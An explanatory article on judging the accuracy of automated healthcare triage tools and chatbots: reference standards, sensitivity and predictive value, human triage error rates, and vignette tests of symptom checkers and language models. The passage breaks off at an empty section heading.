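# AI triage and front-door chatbots in healthcare: how to judge their accuracy and whose interests they serve

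## What automated triage decides, and who stands on each side of it

Triage is the sorting of people by how urgently they need care and what kind they need. Nurses and doctors have long done it face to face or by telephone, and in many health services software now does part of the work. A patient describes a problem to an app, web form or chatbot and gets back a recommendation, called a disposition, such as "emergency department now", "see a doctor this week" or "self-care at home". The software is the patient's front door, meaning the first point of contact with the health service. The operator is the organisation that deploys the software, sets its instructions and pays for it or profits from it. The patient is on one side of the exchange and the operator is on the other, with or without a clinician between them.

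A 58-year-old woman wakes with tightness across her chest, which could come from a pulled muscle, acid reflux or a heart attack. If she is having a heart attack and the system recommends rest at home, it has under-triaged her, meaning that it chose a disposition less urgent than her condition requires. If she has a pulled muscle and the system sends her to an emergency department, it has over-triaged her. Escalation means moving her to a more urgent disposition or handing her case to a human. A system that escalates at the slightest sign of trouble will rarely under-triage patients, but it will over-triage many. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, reports that most symptom checkers tend to over-triage.

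### One patient, four systems

The woman might begin with a symptom checker, a tool that takes a patient through structured questions and returns possible causes, a disposition or both. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) launched one, NHS 111 online, in 2017. Germany's association of statutory health insurance physicians added another to its telephone triage line in 2021. Many checkers run on fixed rules, in some cases taken from a published triage guideline. Some developers use neural networks, and some say only that their product uses "AI". The woman enters her age and sex and chooses from a list of answers. Certain answers are red flags, findings that should trigger escalation whatever else she reports. Kopka and colleagues give the example of severe chest pain with breathlessness, which should lead to emergency care even before the cause is known.

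A rule-based checker always returns the same disposition for the same answers, which makes it easy to test. Its weak point is that it relies on the patient's answers. If the question is "Do you have chest pain?" and she thinks of what she has as tightness, she may tap "no", and the questions about her heart may never appear. Normally no clinician sees the exchange, so only she can overrule the result. She can also ignore the tool and call an ambulance. Avoiding the checker is harder when a clinic puts it before the booking page, because she has to finish the questions before she can ask for an appointment.

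A chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that answers in free language, accepts anything she types. It can also use her health data if she allows it. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data. OpenAI had opened an earlier version to a limited group, and researchers have tested how it handles emergencies. The chatbot replies in prose, which may open with a plain instruction to call an ambulance, or may list six possible causes and mention urgent care near the end. She can reply that it is probably the new rowing machine and get a revised answer, which a fixed questionnaire does not allow. The answer has no formal standing, and OpenAI says ChatGPT "does not replace the care and judgment of qualified medical professionals". She can ignore the advice or choose not to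 use the chatbot at all.

Suppose instead that she fills in the online form of her general practice, the family doctors' surgery where she is registered. Her text, and sometimes her answers to set questions, go into a queue. Staff then screen the requests and direct each patient to a next step. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) observes that software increasingly does some of that sorting before any clinician takes part. The output is a priority or a type of appointment, which determines when she hears back and from whom.

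Practice staff can overrule the software, but the person checking it may not be a clinician. *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, a 2024 report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes a case where a check by staff went wrong. A patient with a history of skin cancer sent in a second request because a skin problem was getting worse, but the second form didn't mention that history. Administrative staff assumed the patient was already under follow-up and marked the request as routine. Two weeks passed before a GP suspected an aggressive cancer and referred the patient urgently. The information was lost between the form, the patient record and the person reading the queue, not through an algorithm's error, but software used at the same step would have the same gap in its information.

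Reports of chest pain can also be missed at this point. *Mark Simpson*, a coroner's report published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, describes a man who phoned NHS 111, the national advice line, about chest pain that had lasted an estimated seven hours. The service sent a detailed summary to his GP practice, where a member of staff without medical qualifications considered it. No GP saw it, including the one who had already referred him urgently to cardiology. The consultation was by telephone and not automated, but the case is relevant because a common assurance about triage software is that a human can overrule it. The value of that assurance depends on which human sees the case and what that person knows.

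Officially, the woman can contact her practice without using the form. NHS England (2025), the body that runs the health service in England, lists phoning and walking in as alternatives, and practices took 31 million phone calls in October 2025. But HSSIB found patients in different parts of the country who believed they could no longer get care from their practice without going online. The skin cancer patient had first gone to the practice in person, and staff sent the patient away to fill in the form.

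Since 1 October 2025, practices have had to keep the form open throughout working hours for *non-urgent* appointment requests, according to NHS England's *Millions more online consultation submissions by patients to practices in September* (2025). A patient with a tight chest therefore has to decide whether her problem is urgent before she reaches the system meant to assess urgency.

If she does get to an emergency department, a nurse assesses her and assigns an urgency level, which sets her place in the queue. Decision support for that nurse typically takes in the main complaint, age, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level, and returns a suggested level or a warning that the nurse's choice looks too low. The nurse can overrule it, and can also see whether the patient is grey and sweating, which a web form cannot capture. The patient may not know that the software exists. She can say that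 she feels worse, or she can leave, but she cannot choose to be triaged without it. Disagreeing with the software is also harder for the nurse when forty people are waiting, because accepting a suggestion may take one click while rejecting it may take a written reason.

### How advice becomes a gate

A gatekeeper is a person or system whose decision controls whether and how fast a patient reaches further care. The practice's sorting software and the emergency department's decision support clearly fit that description. A public chatbot cannot refuse anyone an appointment, but it can have the same effect by influencing the patient's own decision. If a patient with a heart problem reads "this sounds muscular, rest and see how it goes" and decides to stay in bed, her heart goes untreated, just as it would if a receptionist had turned her away.

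Survey evidence suggests that some people do act this way. The polling company Gallup and the nonprofit West Health surveyed more than 5,500 US adults between October and December 2025. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 14% of those who had recently used AI for health information had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of that information. The survey question, given in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, covers only a provider "you otherwise would have seen".

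Gallup estimates that the 14% represents 14 million adults, but that figure deserves some caution. In the same survey, 25% of US adults had used AI for health information, and 14% of that group is about 9 million people, so the estimate presumably rests on a wider count of users. The survey also doesn't show whether people were right to skip their visits. Someone with a cold who stays home on sound advice has avoided an unnecessary visit, and reducing such visits is one purpose of triage.

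Automated advice does not fully determine whether people seek care. Most users still treat the chatbot as an addition to the doctor. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other provider. People also disregard urgent advice. In a US study of a COVID-19 self-triage tool, reviewed by Alamoudi and colleagues, 53% of patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

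People with few other routes to care are probably the least able to get around automated triage. In the Gallup survey, 16% of recent users turned to AI because they could not get access to a provider, and 14% because they could not pay for a visit. The share who could not pay was 32% in households earning under $24,000 a year, against 2% in those earning $180,000 or more. For people who cannot get or pay for a visit, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no advice. That makes even mediocre advice more valuable, but it also makes under-triage harder to catch, because no clinician will see the patient the following week and notice the mistake.

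The design of an online request system can affect what patients do before they reach anyone. *The Use of Online Consultation Systems and Patient Experience of Primary Care* (Ge and Clarke, 2024) compared two such systems in English general practice, using 287,194 responses to a 2022 patient survey. One system has a short free-text box and a single built-in workflow for staff. The other has a longer form with mixed input, and practices vary in how they handle its requests. Patients of practices that used the longer form heavily had about 28% higher odds of trying self-care before making an appointment, and about 24% lower odds of reporting a good experience of making one, than patients of practices that used it little. With the short form, the trends were reversed.

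The long form may prompt people to manage minor complaints themselves, or it may tire them so much that they give up. A cross-sectional comparison cannot separate these explanations or rule out other differences between the practices. Only 170 of them used the short form, against 2,423 with the long one. Still, anyone judging a system has reason to count the people who abandon a form as well as those who receive a disposition.

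### How many people use these systems

General practices in England received 2.7 million online requests in October 2023. In October 2025 they received 8.3 million, according to Alamoudi and colleagues. Of these, 5.5 million were clinical, according to NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, October 2025* (2025). The monthly total rose to 9.8 million in June 2026, including 6.5 million clinical requests, according to NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, June 2026* (2026).

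These request counts do not show how many requests software sorted, and in many practices a person still reads each one. Part of the growth reflects better coverage, since two more suppliers began submitting data in October 2025. The rate per 1,000 registered patients in participating practices is less affected by that change, and it also rose, from 135.8 in October 2025 to 157.7 in June 2026. The automated share is likely to grow, with a national rollout of AI triage through the NHS App announced for England in 2026.

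Alamoudi and colleagues report that Rwanda's national telemedicine service, babyl, handled almost 3.9 million consultations with AI-supported triage from 2019 to 2023. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (Furere, Absolomon and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots that triaged patients' concerns, recommended treatment and arranged appointments with remote doctors according to severity. The service reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities before it halted in September 2023 for a redesign. Nurses and doctors staffed it throughout, so the 3.9 million figure is not a count of decisions made by software alone.

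General-purpose chatbots now operate on a larger scale than either. In July 2026, OpenAI said that by its own count more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, which include questions about recipes and lab results. US surveys measure triage more directly. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF asked a similar question about the past year and put the last figure at 16%. Either figure means that roughly 40 million American adults have used a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor.

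Research has not kept pace with this use. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for prospective studies of AI triage with real patients in primary care, published between January 2015 and November 2025, and found only four. All four tested rule-based or decision-tree tools, and none tested a language model.

### Throughput, cost and patient welfare

An operator may want a triage system to increase throughput, cut costs, improve patient welfare, or do all three. Throughput is the number of patients a service handles in a given time. A practice in Sheffield told NHS England that online requests had "obliterated the 8am rush" of phone calls, which is a gain in throughput. Cost is what the operator spends on each patient. Savings are not guaranteed. Kopka and colleagues cite an NHS evaluation in which symptom checkers did not seem to reduce people's use of health care. Patient welfare is whether people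 end up in better health, with less pain, worry and wasted time. For a common cold, all three objectives favour staying at home. For the woman with the tight chest, they can conflict. Suppose that of every hundred women who give her answers, two are having a heart attack. Telling all hundred to rest saves the operator a hundred assessments today, but it harms the two women and perhaps the budget of a hospital the operator does not run. An operator that earns a fee for each visit has the opposite incentive and may profit from over-triage.

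## Fixing the right answer and counting the errors

To measure how often a triage system is wrong, evaluators first have to decide what the right disposition was for each patient. The judgement or outcome they use for this is the reference standard, and changing it can change the score a great deal. *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage* (Schmitz-Grosz, Sommer-Meyer and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a Swiss phone line for parents of sick children. Hospital triage staff saw 556 of the children after the call and judged that the line had got the urgency right for 78.2% of them. The service's own expert panel then listened to recordings of the 121 calls that hospital staff had marked wrong, and the figure rose to 91.7%. The panel did not review the 435 calls marked right, so its review could only raise the score.

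### Choosing a reference standard

A panel of doctors most often sets the right answer. In most of the 19 studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed, two or more doctors rated each case separately and then discussed their disagreements. In a few, the authors set the answers themselves or relied on a single triage nurse. In *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) recommend having two panels rate the cases independently and then discuss them until they agree.

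The weakness of using a panel of doctors to set the right answer is that doctors often disagree about urgency. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found very low agreement among experts, and a review of emergency triage which concluded that a "correct" answer for an individual patient probably does not exist. Discussion will still produce a single answer, so it is worth asking for the panel's ratings from before the discussion. It is also worth asking what information the panel saw, because doctors who had test results that no patient could have typed into an app were answering a different question from the one put to the app.

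A nurse's triage is a cheaper standard, and it comes from a real encounter. The largest set of scored patients in the review by Alamoudi and colleagues, 877 people in Finland, was used to test a symptom checker this way. The drawback is that every disagreement counts against the software, even when the nurse was wrong, so the software can at best match the nurse.

A published guideline gives consistent answers, but it can make a test circular. Ilicki and colleagues took 69 cases from reports to Sweden's health care inspectorate, all involving errors in telephone triage, and had seven doctors enter them into a symptom checker. In 91% of the trials they kept, the checker's disposition matched the national triage guideline. But the checker's logic is built on that same guideline, so the figure mostly measures how faithfully the developers turned the guideline into software. That is still worth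 knowing, and the test did reveal gaps where the checker failed to ask a necessary question, but it could not reveal a mistake in the guideline. In two cases of children with excessive thirst or urination, the developers had deliberately set a lower urgency than the guideline when the child had no other warning signs. The study counted all those trials as under-triage, whether or not the change was sensible.

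Evaluators can also use hospital records to check what care patients later used. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, linked 3.6 million adult NHS 111 calls with later emergency visits. But later care is a flawed test of the advice, because people partly do what the line tells them. Of callers told to go to an emergency department, 68.6% went within 48 hours. In the self-care group, which includes people who hung up before getting any advice, 18.2% went.

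A hypothetical system that tosses a coin for each of 1,000 callers shows how far advice alone could distort a score. If callers respond at those rates however ill they are, 343 of the 500 told to go will go, as will 91 of the 500 told to stay at home. An evaluator who treats attendance as proof of need would conclude that the system had identified 343 of the 434 people who needed emergency care, or 79%. The real distortion is smaller, because callers told to go are presumably sicker on average. It also varies with how often callers follow advice. In another NHS 111 study, *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, only 42% of those told to attend an emergency department did so, compared with 5% of those told to look after themselves.

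Admission to hospital is a better marker, since a doctor has to agree to it. Attendance against advice is also informative. Lewis and colleagues found that 36.7% of callers who went to an emergency department after NHS 111 had advised self-care or primary care were admitted to hospital. The advice cannot have caused those visits, though some patients may have got worse after the call. Neither marker covers people who never go to hospital, so a man who follows advice to rest and dies at home looks like a success unless the evaluators also check death records.

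The last option is to use the final diagnosis as the right answer. Spek, Dobbe and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage*, count Dutch phone triage as accurate when callers with a life-threatening event got high urgency and everyone else got low urgency. This comes closest to what patients care about, but it relies on knowledge that nobody had during the call. If the woman with the tight chest turns out to have a pulled muscle, sending her to hospital counts as an error, although a careful doctor might well have done the same.

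For a front-door system, the most defensible arrangement is probably a panel that sees only what the patient could have reported, with follow-up of real outcomes to catch what the panel missed. Scores based on different standards are hard to combine. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three studies that all used clinicians' triage as the standard but defined "safe" differently. The combined estimate was 91% safe, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 99.5%. They call the result hypothesis-generating, but even that is too strong a description for an interval that wide.

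### Acceptable ranges and merged levels

Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, note that a written case usually describes a new complaint before any scan or blood test, when more than one disposition may be defensible. Ilicki and colleagues had this problem with the case of a 26-year-old woman who had a cough and a heavy feeling in her chest. The right urgency depended on how breathless she was, which was missing from the description. They excluded her case and four others.

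Instead of dropping such cases, evaluators can accept a range of answers, such as "urgent or emergency". A range reflects the uncertainty, and it might have eased the dispute over which cases were really emergencies in a test of ChatGPT Health. But evaluators have to set the range before they see any results, or they will end up widening it to cover the system's mistakes. They should also report where in the range the system's answers fell, because a system that always picks the most urgent acceptable answer gets full marks but may still send too many people to emergency departments.

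Merging urgency levels, by contrast, discards distinctions that the evaluators could have kept. Suppose they combine "emergency department now", "see a doctor within six hours" and "see a doctor this week" into "needs care". A system that tells the woman with the tight chest to book an appointment for Thursday would then score as correct.

In the Finnish study, the symptom checker and the nurse chose exactly the same level for 53.7% of patients, yet the published safety figure was 97.6%. The researchers counted the checker's choice as safe if it was at least as urgent as the nurse's, or if it was less urgent but did not move the patient from urgent care to non-urgent care or self-care. The checker's choice was less urgent than the nurse's for 17.2% of patients. The researchers reviewed 21 critical assessments individually and found no compromised safety, so the 97.6% may be a fair description,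 but a reader who saw only that figure would not know that the checker and the nurse disagreed almost half the time.

Kopka and Feufel recommend reporting three levels (emergency, non-emergency and self-care) so that studies can be compared, then repeating the analysis with finer levels to see whether the result holds. Ilicki and colleagues warn that a three-level scale inevitably raises measured accuracy. It is safest to ask for the full table, which shows how many cases at each reference level the system assigned to each disposition.

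If a single number is necessary, quadratic weighted kappa at least accounts for how far each rating is from the right answer. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use it for a five-level urgency scale in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so a miss by four levels counts sixteen times as much as a miss by one. But the penalty is the same in both directions, so rating a dying patient as routine counts no more than rating a routine patient as dying. Evaluators therefore still need to count under-triage separately.

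### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

With the answers fixed, evaluators choose a cut-off, for example "emergency department now" against anything less urgent, and sort the cases into four counts. True positives (TP) are emergencies that the system escalated, and false negatives (FN) are emergencies that it missed. False positives (FP) are false alarms, where the system escalated someone without an emergency. True negatives (TN) are the remaining patients, whom it rightly did not escalate. Three measures follow:

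- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of emergencies that the system catches.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of non-emergencies that it leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real.

Suppose that 10,000 people use a front-door chatbot with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% of them have an emergency. The chatbot catches 180 of the 200 emergencies and misses 20. It also raises a false alarm for 10% of the other 9,800 people, or 980. Only 180 of its 1,160 alarms are real, about 16%.

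The table repeats the sum for a setting where 10% of patients have an emergency.

| Per 10,000 contacts | 2% emergencies | 10% emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 200 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 180 | 900 |
| Missed | 20 | 100 |
| False alarms | 980 | 900 |
| PPV | 16% | 50% |
| Emergencies among patients not escalated | 1 in 442 | 1 in 82 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a system that never escalates | 98% | 90% |

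The system is the same in both columns, but half of its alarms are real in the second. In general, with prevalence *p* (the share of contacts that are emergencies):

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

A PPV measured in an emergency department is therefore a poor guide to how the same software will perform on a public website, where emergencies are rarer. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better, but not perfectly, because people who consult an app early may have milder and vaguer symptoms than people already at a hospital.

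The bottom row shows why overall accuracy should be distrusted. At 2% prevalence, a system that tells everyone to stay at home misses every emergency but is still 98% accurate, eight points higher than the useful system.

Rare emergencies also make sensitivity hard to measure. One study in Alamoudi and colleagues' review reported 100% sensitivity for emergencies after identifying ten out of ten, a result compatible with a true sensitivity of about 70%. Even the 10,000 contacts above contain only 200 emergencies, so a measured sensitivity of 90% is compatible with a true value between about 85% and 93%. A reader judging a reported sensitivity needs to know how many emergencies the evaluation included, not how many patients.

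Developers balance misses against false alarms by choosing a threshold, the estimated probability of serious illness above which the system escalates a case. The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary trip.

### How often people get it wrong

People make many triage errors too. The best evidence from emergency departments concerns the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale used in more than 70% of US emergency departments. Nurses assign level I to patients who need life-saving treatment at once and level II to others at high risk. For everyone else, they predict how many types of resource, such as blood tests, X-rays or intravenous fluids, the patient will need. Two or more means level III, one means level IV and none means level V.

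*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. No panel could read that many records, so a team of emergency doctors and nurses wrote rules for judging each triage level by the care the patient later received. Under these rules, a level III patient who went on to need a critical drug or help with breathing was under-triaged, and a level II or III patient who used fewer than two types of resource was over-triaged.

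By these rules, nurses mis-triaged 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%. They assigned level I or II to 65.9% of patients who turned out to need a critical intervention (sensitivity) and a less urgent level to 83.4% of those who did not (specificity). Those rates and the number of patients at each level imply that about 3% of visits involved a critical intervention, and that only about one in nine patients rated I or II needed one.

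The 3.3% and the 65.9% describe the same nurses. They missed a third of critically ill patients, but those misses make up only about 1% of all visits because so few patients are critically ill. The rest of the 3.3% are milder errors, such as assigning level V to a patient who needed one test. A supplier could truthfully advertise "3% under-triage" for a product that misses a third of critically ill patients, so the first thing to ask about any under-triage rate is what it is a percentage of.

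The follow-up study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), selected patients by diagnosis. It applied the same rules in the same departments to 5,929 patients with a bleed around the brain, a tear in the aorta or a major heart attack. Nurses under-triaged 36.7% of them. Many patients did not have typical symptoms. Fewer than half of those with a torn aorta came in with chest pain, and fewer than half of those with a brain bleed came in with a headache. Because everyone in the sample was seriously ill, the study cannot show how many false alarms would have come with catching every case.

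The delays varied by condition. Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta waited 8.9 minutes longer for a scan order and 17.6 minutes longer for a drug to slow the heart, and they were transferred or admitted 64 minutes later. For brain bleeds, the scan order came only 2.4 minutes later, but blood-pressure drugs came 33.3 minutes later. For heart attacks there was no meaningful delay, because these departments order a heart tracing within about five minutes for anyone who might be having one, whatever the triage level. That tracing is part of the reason patients can survive a heart attack that a nurse under-triages, and the woman at home with a chatbot has no equivalent check.

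The 2025 study also found errors in its own reference standard. Two of the authors checked a sample of records by hand and agreed with more than 95% of the "under-triage" and "correct" labels but fewer than half of the "over-triage" ones. Some of the patients labelled "over-triage" had been so obviously ill that ambulance crews had alerted the heart team in advance. They passed through the emergency department too fast to receive any critical treatment there, so the rules classified them as not having needed level I.

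*Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* gives a range of 49% to 98% for the reported accuracy of telephone triage. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers measured accuracy. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) had 24 doctors assess 1,294 recorded calls to Danish out-of-hours services. They found clinically relevant under-triage in 3.7% of calls taken by nurses with decision software and in 7.3% of calls taken by GPs. The nurses over-triaged 9.1% of their calls.

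Accuracy was much lower when researchers had people pose as patients and call 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres, and nobody at the centres noticed. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* reports that staff reached the right outcome in 58% of those calls and underestimated the urgency in 41%. The callers described moderate or minor problems, which staff are known to handle less accurately than obvious emergencies.

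Training shifts the balance between the two kinds of error. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, followed 98,946 NHS 111 calls in which a call handler without medical training triaged the patient first and a clinician, usually a nurse, did so again. Both used decision software. Of patients who attended an emergency department within 24 hours, the call handlers had recommended care within six hours for 93.5% and the clinicians for 80.4%. When call handlers recommended care within two hours, 20.7% of the patients attended, compared with 46.0% for clinicians. Later attendance is a flawed measure, as described above, but these results suggest that clinicians avoid many false alarms and miss more urgent cases.

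### Human practice or an absolute standard

The argument for judging software against existing human practice is that this is what patients would otherwise get. If nurses miss a third of critically ill patients, a system that misses a fifth is an improvement. Withholding it until it misses only a twentieth would harm patients whom nurses miss in the meantime and the system would have caught. On this view, software should be compared with whoever the patient would otherwise have reached. In an emergency department that is a nurse. Someone using a chatbot at two in the morning may have nobody else to ask, in which case the comparison is with the patient's own judgement. Kopka and colleagues found that laypeople choose the right level of care in 47% to 62% of test cases.

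The human benchmark depends on which study an operator chooses. Published figures for telephone triage range from 49% to 98%, so they can find one that makes almost any product look good. Results also depend on the setting. In Srirag and colleagues' study, three expert clinicians read 50 simulated conversations, with no waiting room to manage, and reached kappas of 0.89 to 0.94 against the reference ESI levels. That is far better agreement than the live record in California would suggest. Existing practice also has faults that no product should copy. In the 2023 study by Sax and colleagues, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients after adjustment for other factors.

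Human errors also depend on which clinician a patient gets. Sexton and colleagues found that the odds of possible under-triage differed about sixteenfold between clinicians at opposite ends of the normal range. A patient who gets a poor triage nurse today may get a good one tomorrow. A rule-based checker with a gap in its questions makes the same mistake for every patient who gives the same answers, across a whole country if the operator is large enough. But the developers can fix that gap for everyone at once, which isn't possible with nurses' errors.

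An absolute standard avoids the shopping around. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* reports that the American College of Surgeons has suggested accepting 5% under-triage and 25% to 35% over-triage for trauma patients. But the article also notes that high over-triage suits places where rapid imaging lets staff downgrade patients soon after they arrive, and a web form can't provide imaging. The 5% limit is demanding as a share of severely injured patients, but as a share of *all* patients it would allow a system to miss every emergency in the 2% example. Ilicki and colleagues point out that no triage system can catch every dangerous condition without a large amount of over-triage, so demanding zero misses would mean sending nearly everyone to hospital.

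Human performance seems the better benchmark for the overall mix of errors, provided that the humans and the software assess the same patients with the same information and are judged against the same reference standard. A human error rate taken from another study does not meet that condition. An absolute rule makes more sense for a short list of red flags where the right answer is not in dispute, such as severe chest pain with breathlessness. Telling that patient to go to bed is unacceptable, even if a tired nurse might have done the same.

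## Testing on written cases: symptom checkers and language models

Most published accuracy figures for triage software come from vignettes, short written descriptions of patients used as test items. A vignette of the woman with the tight chest might say how old she is, when the tightness began and that she smokes. A tester enters it into the system, records the disposition and compares it with the reference standard. The method is cheap, puts no patient at risk and lets evaluators test several systems on the same cases.

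### Building and running the test

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in unusual detail in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. They gathered 228 candidate questions from patient websites and their own scenarios, and kept 150 about breathing problems, split equally between low, moderate and high risk. For each question, a panel of five clinicians wrote down the right level of care, any acceptable alternatives, the warning signs a reply should mention and the mistakes that could hurt someone. The panel locked these answers before any model replied. The team then asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 each question twice, in separate conversations, and removed the models' names before two respiratory physicians scored the replies.

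Smaller studies skip much of this. For *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, Brown (2025) wrote ten cases, decided the right answers alone and ran each case once. NHS 111 online, ChatGPT and Gemini all scored nine out of ten, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. NHS 111 online and the chatbots also erred in opposite directions. NHS 111 online offered a call from a nurse to a patient with acute glaucoma, which can quickly destroy sight, while both chatbots sent a patient with a kidney infection to the emergency department when a GP could have treated it.

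Entering the cases is hard because a symptom checker asks about things the vignette doesn't mention. Testers usually answer "no" or "not sure" to these questions, and they also make mistakes. In the Swedish study by Ilicki and colleagues, the seven doctors who entered the cases added or left out symptoms in 58 of 448 attempts, about one in eight. Having several people enter each case shows how much the result depends on who enters it, but most of the studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed relied on one person.

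Chatbots add another problem because someone has to convert their prose replies into a disposition. Brown scored each reply by its most urgent option. Gemini therefore got full marks for a suspected ectopic pregnancy, a life-threatening emergency, although its reply also suggested less urgent places to go. A patient who wanted to avoid hospital might choose one of those.

### What the older tests found

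In the 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues, the accuracy of individual symptom checkers ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%. Language models scored between 57.8% and 76.0%, and laypeople without a tool between 47.3% and 62.4%. The range for laypeople looks narrow partly because the figures are group averages. No study reported how the best and worst individuals did, so nobody can compare them with the best and worst apps.

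The wide range of scores for symptom checkers reflects differences between tests as well as between products. Symptomate scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another. Even within a study, apps may be scored on different cases. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* covers 22 apps and 45 cases, which should have given 990 results but gave only 796, because most of the apps could not process every case. Some accepted only adults, and others only children. An app scored only on the cases it can handle may get an easier test than its competitors.

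Averages by urgency level are more useful than the overall ranges:

| Right disposition | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-emergency care | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

Laypeople recognised emergencies about as well as the software did. They had much more trouble deciding whether they needed care at all. The language models didn't help with this because they told almost everyone to see a doctor.

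The language-model figures are out of date, since the strongest model tested was GPT-4, and they come from only five of the 19 studies. The evidence is also less varied than it appears, because ten of the 19 studies used the same set of 45 cases, first published in 2015, or cases adapted from it. Those ten include three of the five language-model studies. Reusing published cases makes results easier to compare, but after ten years a model's training text may well include the cases and their answers.

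### Tests of newer models

Newer models have not consistently improved on those scores. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) ran 22 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, ten times on each of 45 descriptions that people had posted online when they were unsure whether to seek care. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 got 217 of 450 answers wrong, and 216 of those errors were over-triage.

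In 30 of the 45 cases, the right answer was an ordinary visit to a doctor. A system that recommended this every time would have scored 67%, only seven points below the best model and well above GPT-5.2's 52%. Readers can check any accuracy figure this way by working out the score a system would get if it always gave the most common right answer.

The researchers also tried taking the least urgent of each model's ten answers. This raised accuracy on self-care cases by 14 percentage points on average, but they warn against using it with patients. The set contained only two emergencies, and GPT-5 missed them in two or three of its 20 attempts. Taking the least urgent answer would miss an emergency whenever even one of the ten answers did.

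Tests with more emergencies have had mixed results. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 50 cases in Chinese, running each case three times, in August 2026. Half of the cases needed an emergency department. Overall accuracy was 89%. GPT-5.6 Sol and three others sent every emergency to hospital every time, and the weakest, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 93% of the time. The chatbots were less reliable at telling patients who could stay at home from those who needed a clinic, getting between 52% and 88% of the stay-at-home cases right. Urologists found dangerous errors, meaning ones that could cause harm, delay or unsafe self-treatment, in 3.1% of replies.

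Xiao and colleagues found more missed emergencies. Of their 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. The urology test used different models, but the subject probably matters too. A twisted testicle or an inability to urinate is hard to mistake for something minor, whereas breathlessness can mean a panic attack or a clot in the lung. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports even worse results, though the test is disputed, partly because of its answer format.

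*MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, tests the most recent models. Twenty models read 900 summaries of synthetic patients, of the kind a GP might see before an appointment, and had to flag those who needed more than a routine visit. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of the serious cases and flagged 27.7% of the benign ones. GPT-6 Astra missed 2.2% and flagged 27.3%. The older GPT-5.2 missed a similar share of serious cases, 2.0%, but flagged 40.4% of the benign ones, so the recent improvement has been in reducing false alarms.

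Those are good results, but where serious illness is rare, a false-alarm rate of 27% or 28% means that most alarms are false. If 2% of a system's users were seriously ill, it would raise about 14 false alarms for every correct one. An operator that picks a small, cheap model could also miss far more serious cases. Llama 3.1 8B missed 49% of them. The answer key needs stronger validation too. Cortico checked it against the judgements of AI reviewers, some of which were models in the ranking, and clinicians are still checking it.

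### Cases that people had already got wrong

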